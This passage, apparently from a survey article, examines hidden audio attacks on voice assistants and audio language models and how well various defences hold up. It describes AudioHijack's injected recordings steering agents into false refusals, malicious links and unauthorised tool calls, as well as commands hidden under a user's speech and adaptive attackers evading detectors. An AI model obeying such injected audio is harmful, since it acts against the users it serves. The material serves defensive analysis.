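The recordings for the first two agents came from open versions of the same models. Those for Voxtral Small came from Voxtral Mini, which processes sound with the same component but has a different, much smaller language model. The attacks succeeded less often on Voxtral Small, especially for malicious links, which the model has to reproduce exactly.

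These rates are higher than an attacker should expect, because Chen and colleagues sent the agents only cases that had already succeeded on the local model. An attacker can choose the most effective recording in advance, but not the request that the user will combine it with. If 85% of cases succeed locally and 58% of those also succeed on the agent, the overall rate is about 49%, or higher if some cases that fail locally work on the agent.

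The agents were also simpler than most finished products. Chen and colleagues accessed them through the companies' programming interfaces and supplied the tool definitions themselves. Microsoft made a similar point in its reply, quoted in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a copy of an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The company said the researchers had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas developers usually build models into applications and can add further protection. This describes the experiment fairly but does not show that the added protection works. Chen and colleagues had reported the weakness to both companies. Mistral did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

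Chen told IEEE Spectrum that closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little is known about how they work. He added that these models often contain openly available parts, such as the component that first processes the sound, and that his team was investigating whether an attacker could target those parts. The published results do not show that AudioHijack works on a closed model.

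The AudioHijack paper reports no test in which a loudspeaker played the altered audio to a microphone, and it leaves phones, smart speakers and complete platforms to future work. Chen said that newer, unpublished experiments had injected audio into a live voice chat. Playing the audio aloud could be difficult. Echoes stopped all of Qin and colleagues' masked examples from working until they redesigned them, and AudioHijack depends on a precise pattern of echoes, to which a room would add its own. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues report in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that related attacks on models such as Qwen2-Audio do work in real-world settings. In one of these, the attacker plays noise during a conversation to make the model's answers worse.

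The missing test matters less when the recording reaches the model as a file, as when someone uploads a podcast to be summarised or an agent fetches audio from messages and web pages by itself. The file may still be compressed and otherwise processed on the way, which Bagdasaryan told IEEE Spectrum could weaken the attack.

Futurism described a different danger, in which a video playing in the background takes over a nearby smart speaker. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

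### Imperceptible, inaudible or unsuspicious

Most earlier attacks on recognisers added a faint sound to a recording. AudioHijack instead convolves the recording with short patterns of echoes. A room alters sound in the same way, so the perturbation resembles reverberation, the blend of echoes that makes a voice sound different in a church than in a bedroom. Chen and colleagues call the result imperceptible.

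Automatic measures support this. For speech, the echo method had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 dB, so the difference between the altered recording and the reference had about 1/850 of the recording's power. A standard estimate of speech quality was 3.16 on a scale that ends at 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that add noise. Estimated intelligibility was 0.92 out of 1. The echo method also had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the methods that add noise for music and other sounds.

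For the echo method, however, Chen and colleagues compared the altered audio with a copy of the original recording to which they had added natural reverberation. Suppose the attack makes a voice recorded in a carpeted studio sound as if it were recorded in a tiled bathroom. Comparing the result with a bathroom version gives an excellent score, although anyone who knew the original would hear the change. The measures therefore support the claim that the altered audio is close to an ordinary recording with echoes, but not that it is close to the original.

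No listening test supports the claim either. Chen and colleagues state that their experiments involved no human subjects, though they published samples for readers to judge. The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor substitute for a listening test, because in an earlier test of masking, people preferred masked perturbations to much weaker unmasked ones.

Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with masked perturbations because, they say, simple filtering easily removes such perturbations. They cite Eisenhofer and colleagues for this claim, but that study supports it only when attackers do not take the filter into account.

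AudioHijack's audio would be more accurately described as "unsuspicious". Someone who plays a podcast has no original to compare it with and may assume that the speaker was in an echoing room. Reverberation is common enough in recordings to need no explanation, unlike static or electronic chatter. Most people would plausibly ignore the change, but this depends on the recording. Echoes might go unnoticed in music, which usually has some already, but seem odd in a news bulletin read in a studio. AudioHijack can also vary the pattern of echoes from one moment to the next, which a real room does not do while the speaker and the microphone stay still.

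To test the claim, researchers would have to play single recordings to people who do not know about the attack and ask whether anything seems wrong.

Press reports often made the stronger claim that the audio was inaudible. Futurism called it "completely undetectable to the human ear", and Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that the ear cannot detect the signals. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, uses "inaudible" in its title. So does CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, although the article describes the changes as "nearly imperceptible" and explains that they resemble reverberation. FeedBagel's *Hidden audio signals can hijack AI voice assistants into performing unauthorized actions* says users would not hear "a thing",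 but also says a call might have "a little more of an echo than usual", which people can hear.

### The defences Chen and colleagues tried

No defence had been designed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from other settings. The simplest was a written warning that the model received before the user's request. It explained auditory prompt injection, gave examples and told the model to ignore injected instructions. On Voxtral Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six behaviours, and by more for the other two, refusals and malicious links.

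They then had the model check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. The check almost never caught a false refusal or a claim that the audio was inaudible, since either can look like an honest answer. It caught openly malicious behaviour more often.

Another detector hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Adversarial examples are often fragile, so the change should differ between altered and ordinary recordings. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This detector scored between 0.71 and 0.85. WaveGuard, which distorts the audio instead, scored below 0.6 after Chen and colleagues adapted it to these models.

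The best detector used the attention that makes the attack work. For each part of the network that computes attention, it subtracts the weight on the user's request from the weight on the audio:

$$D = W_{audio} - W_{request}$$

If the audio receives a weight of 0.2 and the request 0.5, *D* is −0.3. If an altered recording shifts weight from the request to the audio, so that the audio receives 0.5 and the request 0.2, *D* is +0.3. A simple classifier learned to separate altered from ordinary recordings by these differences. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were altered (a precision of 0.98), and it flagged 93% of the altered recordings (a recall of 0.93).

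The detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged recordings that are actually altered, depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and ordinary recordings, the detector would flag 93 altered recordings and about two ordinary ones for every 100 of each. If only one recording in 1,000 were altered, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each real attack. The detector also needs access to the model's internal weights, so a developer who only rents a closed model could not normally run it.

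Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and makes the audio draw less attention. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. Overall, this change helps the attacker. Assuming that detection and success are independent, if 90% of attacks work and the detector misses 7%, about 6% both work and escape detection. If 80% work and the detector misses 31%, about 25% do. The adaptive attacker changed only how strongly the audio drew attention, so these results do not show how the detector would perform against a more thorough attacker.

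### Instructions played while the user speaks

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), a separate team, Liu, Li and colleagues, studied an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker had no access to the models' parameters and used ultrasound, garbled speech, foreign languages and dialects instead of a perturbation designed for one model, so the study does not replicate AudioHijack. They tested 11 models, including closed ones such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Audio.

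Liu and colleagues mixed the commands with users' requests in software and recorded which simulated tools each model tried to use. On average, the models followed the hidden command in 49% of trials. The rate was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 69%, and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27%. However, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing each model's attack rate by its rate for ordinary requests gives 0.64 for Flash-Lite and 0.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, a much smaller difference. Flash-Lite may seem resistant largely because it has difficulty following any spoken instruction.

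Across all models, the attacks also cut the share of users' own requests carried out correctly from 76% to 25%. A user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has a reason to suspect a problem, even without hearing the attack.

Liu and colleagues tested playback through the air. At a distance of 50 cm, the average success rate was 69% when the source faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. In single trials at 2, 3, 4 and 5 m, a command in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 cases, but 12 cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

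Twenty volunteers, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, then asked a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant to check the weather and plan a route. They did not know when or how an attack would come. Few noticed the ultrasonic commands, which succeeded in about 60% of trials, but many noticed the garbled ones. When commands were disguised with dialects or similar methods, the volunteers often heard a voice but did not understand the command. The volunteers were few and worked in the laboratory that ran the study, so the results may not hold for the public.

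Liu and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices and blocks the request if a second voice seems to be giving an instruction. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks in the software tests.

| Hidden command | Without the defence (%) | With the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 82 | 34 |
| High-frequency | 71 | 2 |
| In a foreign language | 72 | 29 |
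| In a dialect | 56 | 19 |
| Disguised as a noise texture | 49 | 6 |
| Whispered | 6 | 1 |

The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests when the background was a station, a street, a bus or a park. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting, because it misclassified other people's conversation as injected commands. It would probably do little against AudioHijack, because that attack alters the echoes in a recording and adds no second voice to detect.

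## Removing or detecting hidden signals

A defence against hidden commands can act on the sound before it reaches the microphone, on the recording, or on the neural network and its transcript, and where it acts limits which attacks it can stop. Software that looks for fragile perturbations will usually let an ultrasonic command through, because the microphone has already turned the command into ordinary speech. A filter that blocks ultrasound has no effect on a garbled command played at the frequencies of speech.

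### Before the sound becomes a recording

Filtering out everything above 20 kHz in software cannot stop an ultrasonic command, because the squared term in the microphone's response has already copied the command into the speech band. A 1 kHz tone recovered from ultrasound has the same digital samples as a 1 kHz tone in someone's voice, so no filter can remove one and keep the other.

A useful filter has to come before the component that squares the signal. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) explains why such a filter is hard to add to existing devices. Built-in microphones are usually closed chips with no access to the point just before the amplifier, and their circuits differ from one device to another. An external filter would need its own sound sensor and power supply. Even a filter placed just before the amplifier may be too late. It would be early enough if only the amplifier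 is nonlinear, but *DolphinAttack* found the demodulated tone at the output of the microphone itself.

The filter does not have to be perfect, because the strength of the recovered command is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's pressure. If a filter cuts the pressure to a tenth (20 dB), the command's strength falls to a hundredth (40 dB). To make up for this, the attacker would need ten times the original pressure.

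Manufacturers could also redesign the microphone. One option is a low-gain amplifier like the one in the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted most ultrasonic commands. The amplifier stayed linear at much higher sound levels, but the phone was bad at recognising soft voices. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) suggests turning the membrane away from the microphone's opening, but does not test this design. Ultrasound bends around corners less well than speech does, so it would lose more strength on the way in. An indirect path should also help against lasers, since the microphone whose opening did not lead straight to the membrane produced only about a tenth of the signal.

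Another option is to add a microphone that records ultrasound. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), who developed the long-range LipRead attack and a defence against it, consider this enough to detect an attack, because the device could measure the ultrasound directly. Like any hardware change, it would not protect devices people already own.

### A cover for the microphone

MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed cover that weakens ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. It is an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape determines how it affects sound. It contains small cavities with narrow necks, and each absorbs sound near its resonant frequency:

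$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)}$$

Here *v* is the speed of sound (343 metres per second), *h* is the depth of the cavity and *r* is the radius of its neck. If *h* and *r* add up to 4.3 mm, the cavity resonates at about 20 kHz.

One such cavity absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues needed only three, because cavities placed 0.1 mm apart in a row interact and absorb a wider band. In a simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. If this figure refers to pressure, the recovered command would fall to about 2% of its original strength.

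A second structure in the cover, a folded channel, is meant to disrupt adversarial examples by strongly amplifying sound between 2 and 4 kHz. Ning and colleagues say attackers usually put much of the perturbation in this range. The amplification distorts the perturbation, while most of the information in speech lies at lower frequencies.

The researchers tested the cover on nine phones and smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. It stopped every attempt with three ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic attacks from the longest distances reported for those attacks, and more than 93% from 50 cm. It also stopped more than 97% of attempts with five kinds of adversarial example played from 10 cm away. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands from 20 volunteers and a speech synthesiser.

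The protection is less well established than these figures suggest. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts, so even if all 30 fail, the attack's true success rate could be nearly 10%. The rates for unprotected devices come from the original papers on the attacks. For the adversarial examples, those rates range from 65 to 90%, so some attempts would have failed without a cover. The ordinary commands were short requests such as "play music", which a recogniser can get right despite distortion that might spoil dictation.

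The adversarial examples were also not designed to get past the cover. An attacker who has a cover could simulate its effect when designing the perturbation, as Qin and colleagues did with room echoes. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the cover's fixed frequency bands leave it open to attacks that change frequency.

Measurements from five angles detected no laser light passing through the cover. The tests did not include ultrasound sent through a table. Covering the opening may not stop such ultrasound, because Yan and colleagues' attack still worked after they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape.

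The phone version is 40 mm wide and 15 mm thick, and Ning and colleagues call their designs bulky, heavy and unattractive. A smart speaker needs a separate cover for each microphone. Blocking ultrasound can also disable features that depend on it, such as detecting gestures or a nearby person.

### The trace that squaring leaves

If ultrasound reaches the microphone, the recovered command contains an unwanted term, *m*²/2, as well as the speech *m*. The LipRead defence checks the recording for this term, so it needs no new hardware.

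Part of the residue lies below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy. A voice consists of a fundamental frequency and harmonics at multiples of it, each spread over a band about 20 Hz wide. Squaring produces the differences between all the frequencies in a band, so a band containing 120 and 130 Hz adds 10 Hz to the residue. Every harmonic adds energy to the same region, from 0 to about 20 Hz.

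Low-frequency energy is not enough to prove an attack, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it, and a quiet attack produces little. Roy and colleagues found that a detector based on energy alone raised too many false alarms, so they also checked whether the low-frequency energy rises and falls with the strength of the voice's fundamental frequency. The energy an attack leaves follows the voice because it comes from the voice, unlike fan noise.

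A third feature is that the waveform's peaks are larger than its troughs. The square of a number is never negative, so the residue pushes the waveform upwards. In the earlier example of a 1 kHz tone of strength 0.5, the recovered signal has a wanted tone of 0.5*B* and an unwanted one of 0.0625*B*. They add up to 0.5625*B* at the peaks and partly cancel to −0.4375*B* at the troughs. The peaks are therefore about 1.3 times as large as the troughs, whereas in ordinary speech the two are usually closer to equal.

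Roy and colleagues built an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers to test the defence against a strong attack. The array woke an Amazon Echo in half of the attempts from 24 feet (7.3 m) and worked on phones from slightly farther away. The leaked sound stayed 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing. The attack also worked from outside a house through open windows, but failed when doors and windows were closed.

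They then recorded five hours of people speaking commands and seven hours of ultrasonic attacks. The paper's summaries differ slightly, giving a precision of 97 or 98% and a recall of 98 or 99%. Loud background noise caused a few more false alarms but hardly any missed attacks.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to cancel the residue by playing its opposite as ordinary low-frequency sound. This is difficult because low-frequency sound and ultrasound change differently on the way to the microphone, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what to play. Adding low-frequency noise hides the residue's link with the voice, but it also increases the energy below 50 Hz, which the detector also measures. Roy and colleagues tried four types of added noise, and the detector's accuracy stayed above 99%, but they had no proof that other methods would fail.

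Later researchers dispute how robust the defence is. According to Zhang, Ji and colleagues, a 2019 study by He and colleagues found that an attacker can conceal all three features. They also found that the shape of the waveform revealed attacks on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or SE. Ning and colleagues recorded an ultrasonic command 30 times on each of several newer phones. The features' average values differed by 17 to 81% between devices, and the detector classified the command as ordinary speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro.

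Both groups were promoting their own defences, but their results are consistent with the earlier evidence that phones vary widely in how they demodulate ultrasound. Roy and colleagues had expected one set of thresholds to work on every device. Calibrating the detector for each phone model might restore some of its accuracy, but it would not help against an attacker who can conceal the features.

LipRead also depends on the structure of a human voice. Roy and colleagues say it does not cover other signals sent by ultrasound, so it may miss the perturbations used in VRIFLE.

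### Comparing several microphones

EarArray relies on how ultrasound travels around a device, so it does not need to find distortion in the recording. A 25 kHz wave is about 1.4 cm long, while a 500 Hz wave is about 69 cm long. Around a smart speaker 10 cm wide, the 500 Hz wave bends and reaches every side at similar strength, while the 25 kHz wave leaves an acoustic shadow behind the speaker.

The ultrasound's shadow remains measurable after demodulation. If the ultrasound is 6 dB weaker at the back microphone than at the front one, the recovered command is 12 dB weaker there, because demodulation squares the signal. Software can compare the command's strength at each microphone and reject the command if the differences are too large for ordinary speech.

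Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested this on a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-shaped block with three. The cylinder detected ultrasonic commands with about 99% accuracy, and the block with at least 96.8%. The cylinder could also estimate the direction of the attack.

The researchers built their own devices because commercial ones do not give outside developers the separate recordings from each microphone. The results are therefore less certain for real products. The smart speakers they surveyed have all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow should be weaker than on the sides of the cylinder. The microphones must also be equally sensitive, and one that differed from the rest caused some errors even in the laboratory.

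An attacker can fill in the cylinder's shadow by playing the command from two sides. The method detected 85.7% of attacks when two ultrasonic sources stood at equal distances on opposite sides of the cylinder, and did better when the distances were unequal. Roy and colleagues had rejected a similar method in 2018 because two synchronised beams could defeat it.

Comparing the recordings from several microphones should also reveal a laser, which normally reaches only one of them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. EarArray cannot detect masked or garbled commands, because these travel as ordinary audible sound.

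Other detectors are designed to tell whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses the microphones already in a smart speaker. This approach could detect several kinds of hidden command, since nearly all of them need a loudspeaker. But it would also reject harmless requests from a loudspeaker, including those of people who speak with a voice synthesiser.

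### A protective ultrasonic signal

Detecting an attack does not by itself stop it, and switching off the microphone also prevents the owner from using the assistant. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that disrupts ultrasonic commands while leaving the assistant on. The phone's speaker continuously plays a perturbation on an 18 kHz carrier. When there is no attack, the perturbation mostly stays at high frequencies, which the recogniser discards.

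An attack brings the perturbation down towards the speech band. The attacker's carrier, at frequency *f*₍c₎, mixes with the protective signal, at *f*₍x₎, in the microphone's squared term. If *δ* is the perturbation, this adds

$$2B\,\delta\cos(2\pi f_c t)\cos(2\pi f_x t) = B\,\delta\,[\cos(2\pi (f_c-f_x)t)+\cos(2\pi (f_c+f_x)t)]$$

to the recording. With the attacker's carrier at 21 kHz, the perturbation appears around 3 kHz and interferes with the command. The attacker can start at any moment, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues designed the perturbation to work with many different delays.

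On six phones, the defence blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake the assistant with three ultrasonic attacks from 50 cm away. Two of the attacks sent the ultrasound through a table. The owner's ordinary wake phrases still worked during the attacks.

According to the formula, a carrier at 40 kHz would put the perturbation around 22 kHz, outside the range that recognisers use, so the protection should weaken at high carrier frequencies. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead report that it improved slightly as the frequency rose. Other effects in the microphone may contribute, but the formula is not enough to show that the defence works at every frequency.

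Xia and colleagues do not report testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could use a stronger source, or record the protective signal, which repeats, and design a command to withstand it. The phone's speaker must also be able to play the signal, and they found one phone whose speaker was too weak above 16 kHz.

Constant high-frequency sound has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues' hearing tests suggest that some young people may hear it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues object to defences that constantly emit ultrasound, citing reported health effects such as headaches and nausea, and its potential to drive away cats and dogs. How far these drawbacks apply to SUAD depends on the level of its signal, which is low because its speaker is close to the microphone.

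### Comparing transcripts

Small distortions often undo a masked perturbation but rarely change the transcript of ordinary speech. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, use this difference to detect adversarial examples. Their software transcribes a recording *x*, distorts it slightly with a function *g*, and transcribes it again. It raises an alarm if the two transcripts *C*(*x*) and *C*(*g*(*x*)) differ by more than a threshold *t*:

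$$\frac{\text{edits needed to turn one transcript into the other}}{\text{length of the longer transcript}} > t$$

The difference between two transcripts is the number of characters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "open the door" into "open the floor" takes two edits, and the longer text has 14 characters, so the difference is 0.14. In one example, a recogniser transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com". After a small distortion, it transcribed almost exactly what the person had said, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about".

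Hussain and colleagues tried five distortions on 100 pairs of ordinary and altered recordings for each attack. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the detector classified correctly. The untargeted attack is a single perturbation that garbles the transcript of any speech.

| Distortion | Carlini and Wagner's attack (%) | Qin and colleagues' masked attack (%) | Qin and colleagues' attack for simulated rooms (%) | Untargeted attack (%) |
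|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Store each sample less precisely | 98.5 | 99 | 95 | 88 |
| Weaken high and low frequencies | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Rebuild the sound from a mel spectrogram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Rebuild the sound from a model of the vocal tract | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

Even the perturbations designed to survive echoes were easy to detect. Untargeted ones were harder to detect because they are not designed to produce a sentence very different from the original.

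The method leaves the original transcript unchanged, so it disrupts an ordinary request only if it raises a false alarm. Most of the extra processing time comes from transcribing the recording a second time. On the researchers' processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per recording on average, while the distortions took 0.001 to 0.8 seconds. Running both transcriptions at once avoids most of the delay but still takes about twice as much computing as a single transcription.

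An adaptive attacker can design a perturbation that is transcribed as the chosen text both before and after the distortion. An earlier detector by Yang and colleagues transcribed the beginning of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the beginning of the full transcript. According to Hussain and colleagues, later attackers who took this check into account fooled it every time.

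Hussain and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Simple filtering and compression gave less protection than the two methods that rebuild the sound from a representation that keeps little except the features of speech. A perturbation had to survive in that representation to get past these methods, which made it clearly audible. The detector therefore protects better against hidden perturbations than against ones people can hear.

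The result also depends on the attack and the model. WaveGuard did little better than guessing when Chen and colleagues adapted it to detect AudioHijack. It would probably also miss a demodulated ultrasonic command, unless the speech is so distorted that its transcript is unstable.

### Cleaning the recording

Software can try to remove the perturbation and transcribe what is left, rather than raise an alarm. MP3 compression is a simple way to do this because it discards much of the sound that people cannot hear. According to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), several studies have proposed it as a defence. But Carlini and Wagner's perturbations could survive compression if they were louder, and Dompteur's filter for inaudible sound failed against attackers who took the filter into account.

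Hussain and colleagues measured how well their distortions restored the original sentence. The distortions worked best on Qin and colleagues' masked examples and less well on those designed for simulated rooms. Any large change in the transcript reveals a perturbation, even if the distortion fails to recover the right words, so a perturbation can be easy to detect but hard to remove.

Purification replaces these simple distortions with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic speech. In the version based on diffusion models, software first adds random noise to the recording:

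$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,n$$

Here *x* is the recording, *n* is the noise, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the recording remains. The network then removes the noise in small steps, using what it has learned about clean speech. If the noise is 15 dB quieter than the speech and the perturbation is 30 dB quieter than the speech, the noise has about 32 times the power of the perturbation and hides most of its detail. The network is unlikely to restore the perturbation because such patterns rarely occur in clean speech.

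The noise also hides some of the speech, so the network has to estimate the missing parts. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, but too much can turn "drawer" into "door". Such errors could be common, since even the best noise-removal program in de Oliveira and colleagues' tests roughly doubled Parakeet's word error rate on noisy speech. They tested background noise rather than attacks, but any program that rebuilds speech can introduce similar errors.

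Purification also adds another network that an attacker can target. Networks that remove noise are vulnerable to perturbations too, as the experiments on four leading ones showed. An adaptive attacker can treat the purifier and the recogniser as one system and look for a perturbation that works on both. The random noise makes this harder, but the attacker can design the perturbation to work on average over many samples of the noise, as attackers do with simulated rooms.

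### Changing the network

Adversarial training tries to make the recogniser itself less sensitive. During training, software looks for the most damaging small perturbation for each recording, then adjusts the network to give the right transcript anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *y* is the correct transcript, *ℓ* measures the error, and *ε* limits the size of the perturbation *δ*. Finding a damaging perturbation usually takes several steps, each requiring about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

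Adversarial training has produced its clearest results on images. It prevented most of the errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' test on handwritten digits. Hussain and colleagues say that, for images, it resists adaptive attackers better than distorting the input does, but takes much more computation. A speech recogniser has a harder task than a digit classifier because it has to get a whole sequence of words right.

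Adversarial training covers only perturbations of the chosen type and size. A network that resists changes of up to *ε* may still fail against louder ones. It may also lose accuracy on ordinary speech. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of the patterns an attacker can exploit also help the network recognise ordinary inputs, and it has to give them up to become robust.

Randomised smoothing takes a different approach. The software makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and chooses the most common answer. Unlike the other defences, this can provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a device chooses from a fixed list of commands and gives the same answer for a fraction *p* of noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, no perturbation with a total size below

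$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority answer. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, although in practice the software has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies.

For audio, the guarantee covers only very faint perturbations. If *σ* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.9, then *R* is 0.0128, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, so a perturbation spread evenly over them could change each by only 0.0128/√16,000, or about 0.0001. This is 40 dB quieter than the added noise. If the speech is 20 dB louder than the noise, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 60 dB quieter than the speech, which is far below the level of the attacks described earlier.

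Smoothing may still stop perturbations louder than its guarantee covers, as faint noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's first examples. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee only while the recogniser can still transcribe the speech correctly. Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, since a vote among 100 copies requires 100 transcriptions. With unrestricted speech, the copies may all produce slightly different sentences, so the software has to combine them word by word, and the simple guarantee no longer applies.

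### Why accurate detectors raise so many false alarms

As with the detector for AudioHijack, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and in a home they would be extremely rare. Suppose one request in a million is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary requests. A million requests then produce one correct alarm and

$$999{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

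false ones. Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real, even though the detector classifies 99% of requests correctly.

LipRead achieved a precision of 98% and a recall of 99% on test recordings that contained seven hours of attacks for every five hours of ordinary speech. If the number of commands followed the same proportion, it would raise false alarms on about 3% of ordinary commands. With one attack in a million requests, that is roughly 28,000 false alarms per attack.

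A detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million to raise only one false alarm for every real attack. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Hussain and colleagues used 100 ordinary recordings for each attack. If a detector raises no false alarms on that many recordings, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million ordinary requests without a false alarm.

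Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If two independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, both would flag only one ordinary request in 10,000. With one attack per million requests, that still leaves about 100 false alarms per attack. But loud noise can confuse both detectors at once, and if an alarm requires both, an attacker has to evade only one.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the device responds to them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who makes 20 requests a day would have one about every five days. This may be tolerable if the assistant only asks for confirmation, but much less so if it refuses the request or switches off the microphone. Defences that block or weaken the signal, such as a cover, avoid this problem because they do not have to detect attacks.

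### Matching defences to signals

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems* that earlier defences treated each kind of attack separately. Most of the defences described here still cover only one or two kinds. In the table, "ultrasonic speech" includes near-ultrasonic commands, and "no" means the defence does not act on the property that makes the command work.

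| Defence | Ultrasonic speech | Laser | Masked perturbation | Garbled command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the nonlinear component | Yes, but hard to add to existing devices | No | No | No |
| Cover over the microphone (MetaGuardian) | Blocked in tests through the air | Blocked the light in tests | Blocked in tests without an adaptive attacker | Not tested |
| Search for the squared residue (LipRead) | Detected, but unreliable on some phones | No | No | No |
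| Comparison of microphones (EarArray) | Detected on purpose-built devices; weaker against two sources | Expected, not tested | No | No |
| Protective ultrasonic signal (SUAD) | Blocked in tests without an adaptive attacker | No | No | No |
| Comparison of transcripts (WaveGuard) | No | No | Detected; some versions force an adaptive attacker to add audible noise | Not tested |
| Compression or purification | No | No | Can remove weak perturbations; adaptive attackers can design for it | Uncertain |
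| Adversarial training | No | No | Can reduce sensitivity to the perturbations used in training | Uncertain |
| Randomised smoothing | No | No | Guaranteed only for very faint perturbations and a fixed list of commands | Uncertain |

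## What a hidden command needs in order to cause harm

A hidden sound that gets past every filter and detector has still not harmed anyone. The argument that such sounds are a serious threat rests on four premises:

1. The signal arrives without anyone noticing it.
2. A system that the attacker does not know in detail interprets it as intended.
3. The system accepts it as an authorised request.
4. The resulting action does damage.

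The chance of harm is the product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3 \times P_4$$

Each factor is the probability that a premise holds if the earlier ones do. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.036, so about one attempt in 28 would cause harm. A defender who brings any one of the four close to zero prevents nearly all the harm, even if the other three stay high.

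### Arriving unnoticed

A command does not have to be hidden if nobody is at home. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, found that Amazon's Echo speakers obeyed commands they were playing themselves, for example from an internet radio station. The commands were ordinary computer-generated speech. In tests across three households, everyone in the same room could hear them, as could two-thirds of people behind a wall and a closed door, but nobody heard them from a non-adjacent room more than 7 m away. Esposito and colleagues suggest that an attacker might wait until night.

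In tests, hidden commands made with existing methods sometimes worked, but too rarely for an attacker to rely on them. Hiding a command lets an attacker use it while the owner is awake and nearby, but usually makes it less reliable.

The device's response can also give the attack away, although people may notice that something is wrong without suspecting an attack. An Echo shows a green light during a call, but in a survey of 18 owners by Esposito and colleagues, only 27% knew what the light meant. The researchers also ran a program that impersonated Alexa in the three households. Everyone noticed slow or wrong replies, but only one person switched the device off.

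### Being understood by an unfamiliar system

Ultrasonic and laser commands are already speech signals when they reach the recogniser, so the attacker needs to know about the microphone but not the recogniser's neural network. Garbled commands also work on many systems, because recognisers compute similar features from audio. Abdullah and colleagues made their garbled commands without access to any recogniser's parameters.

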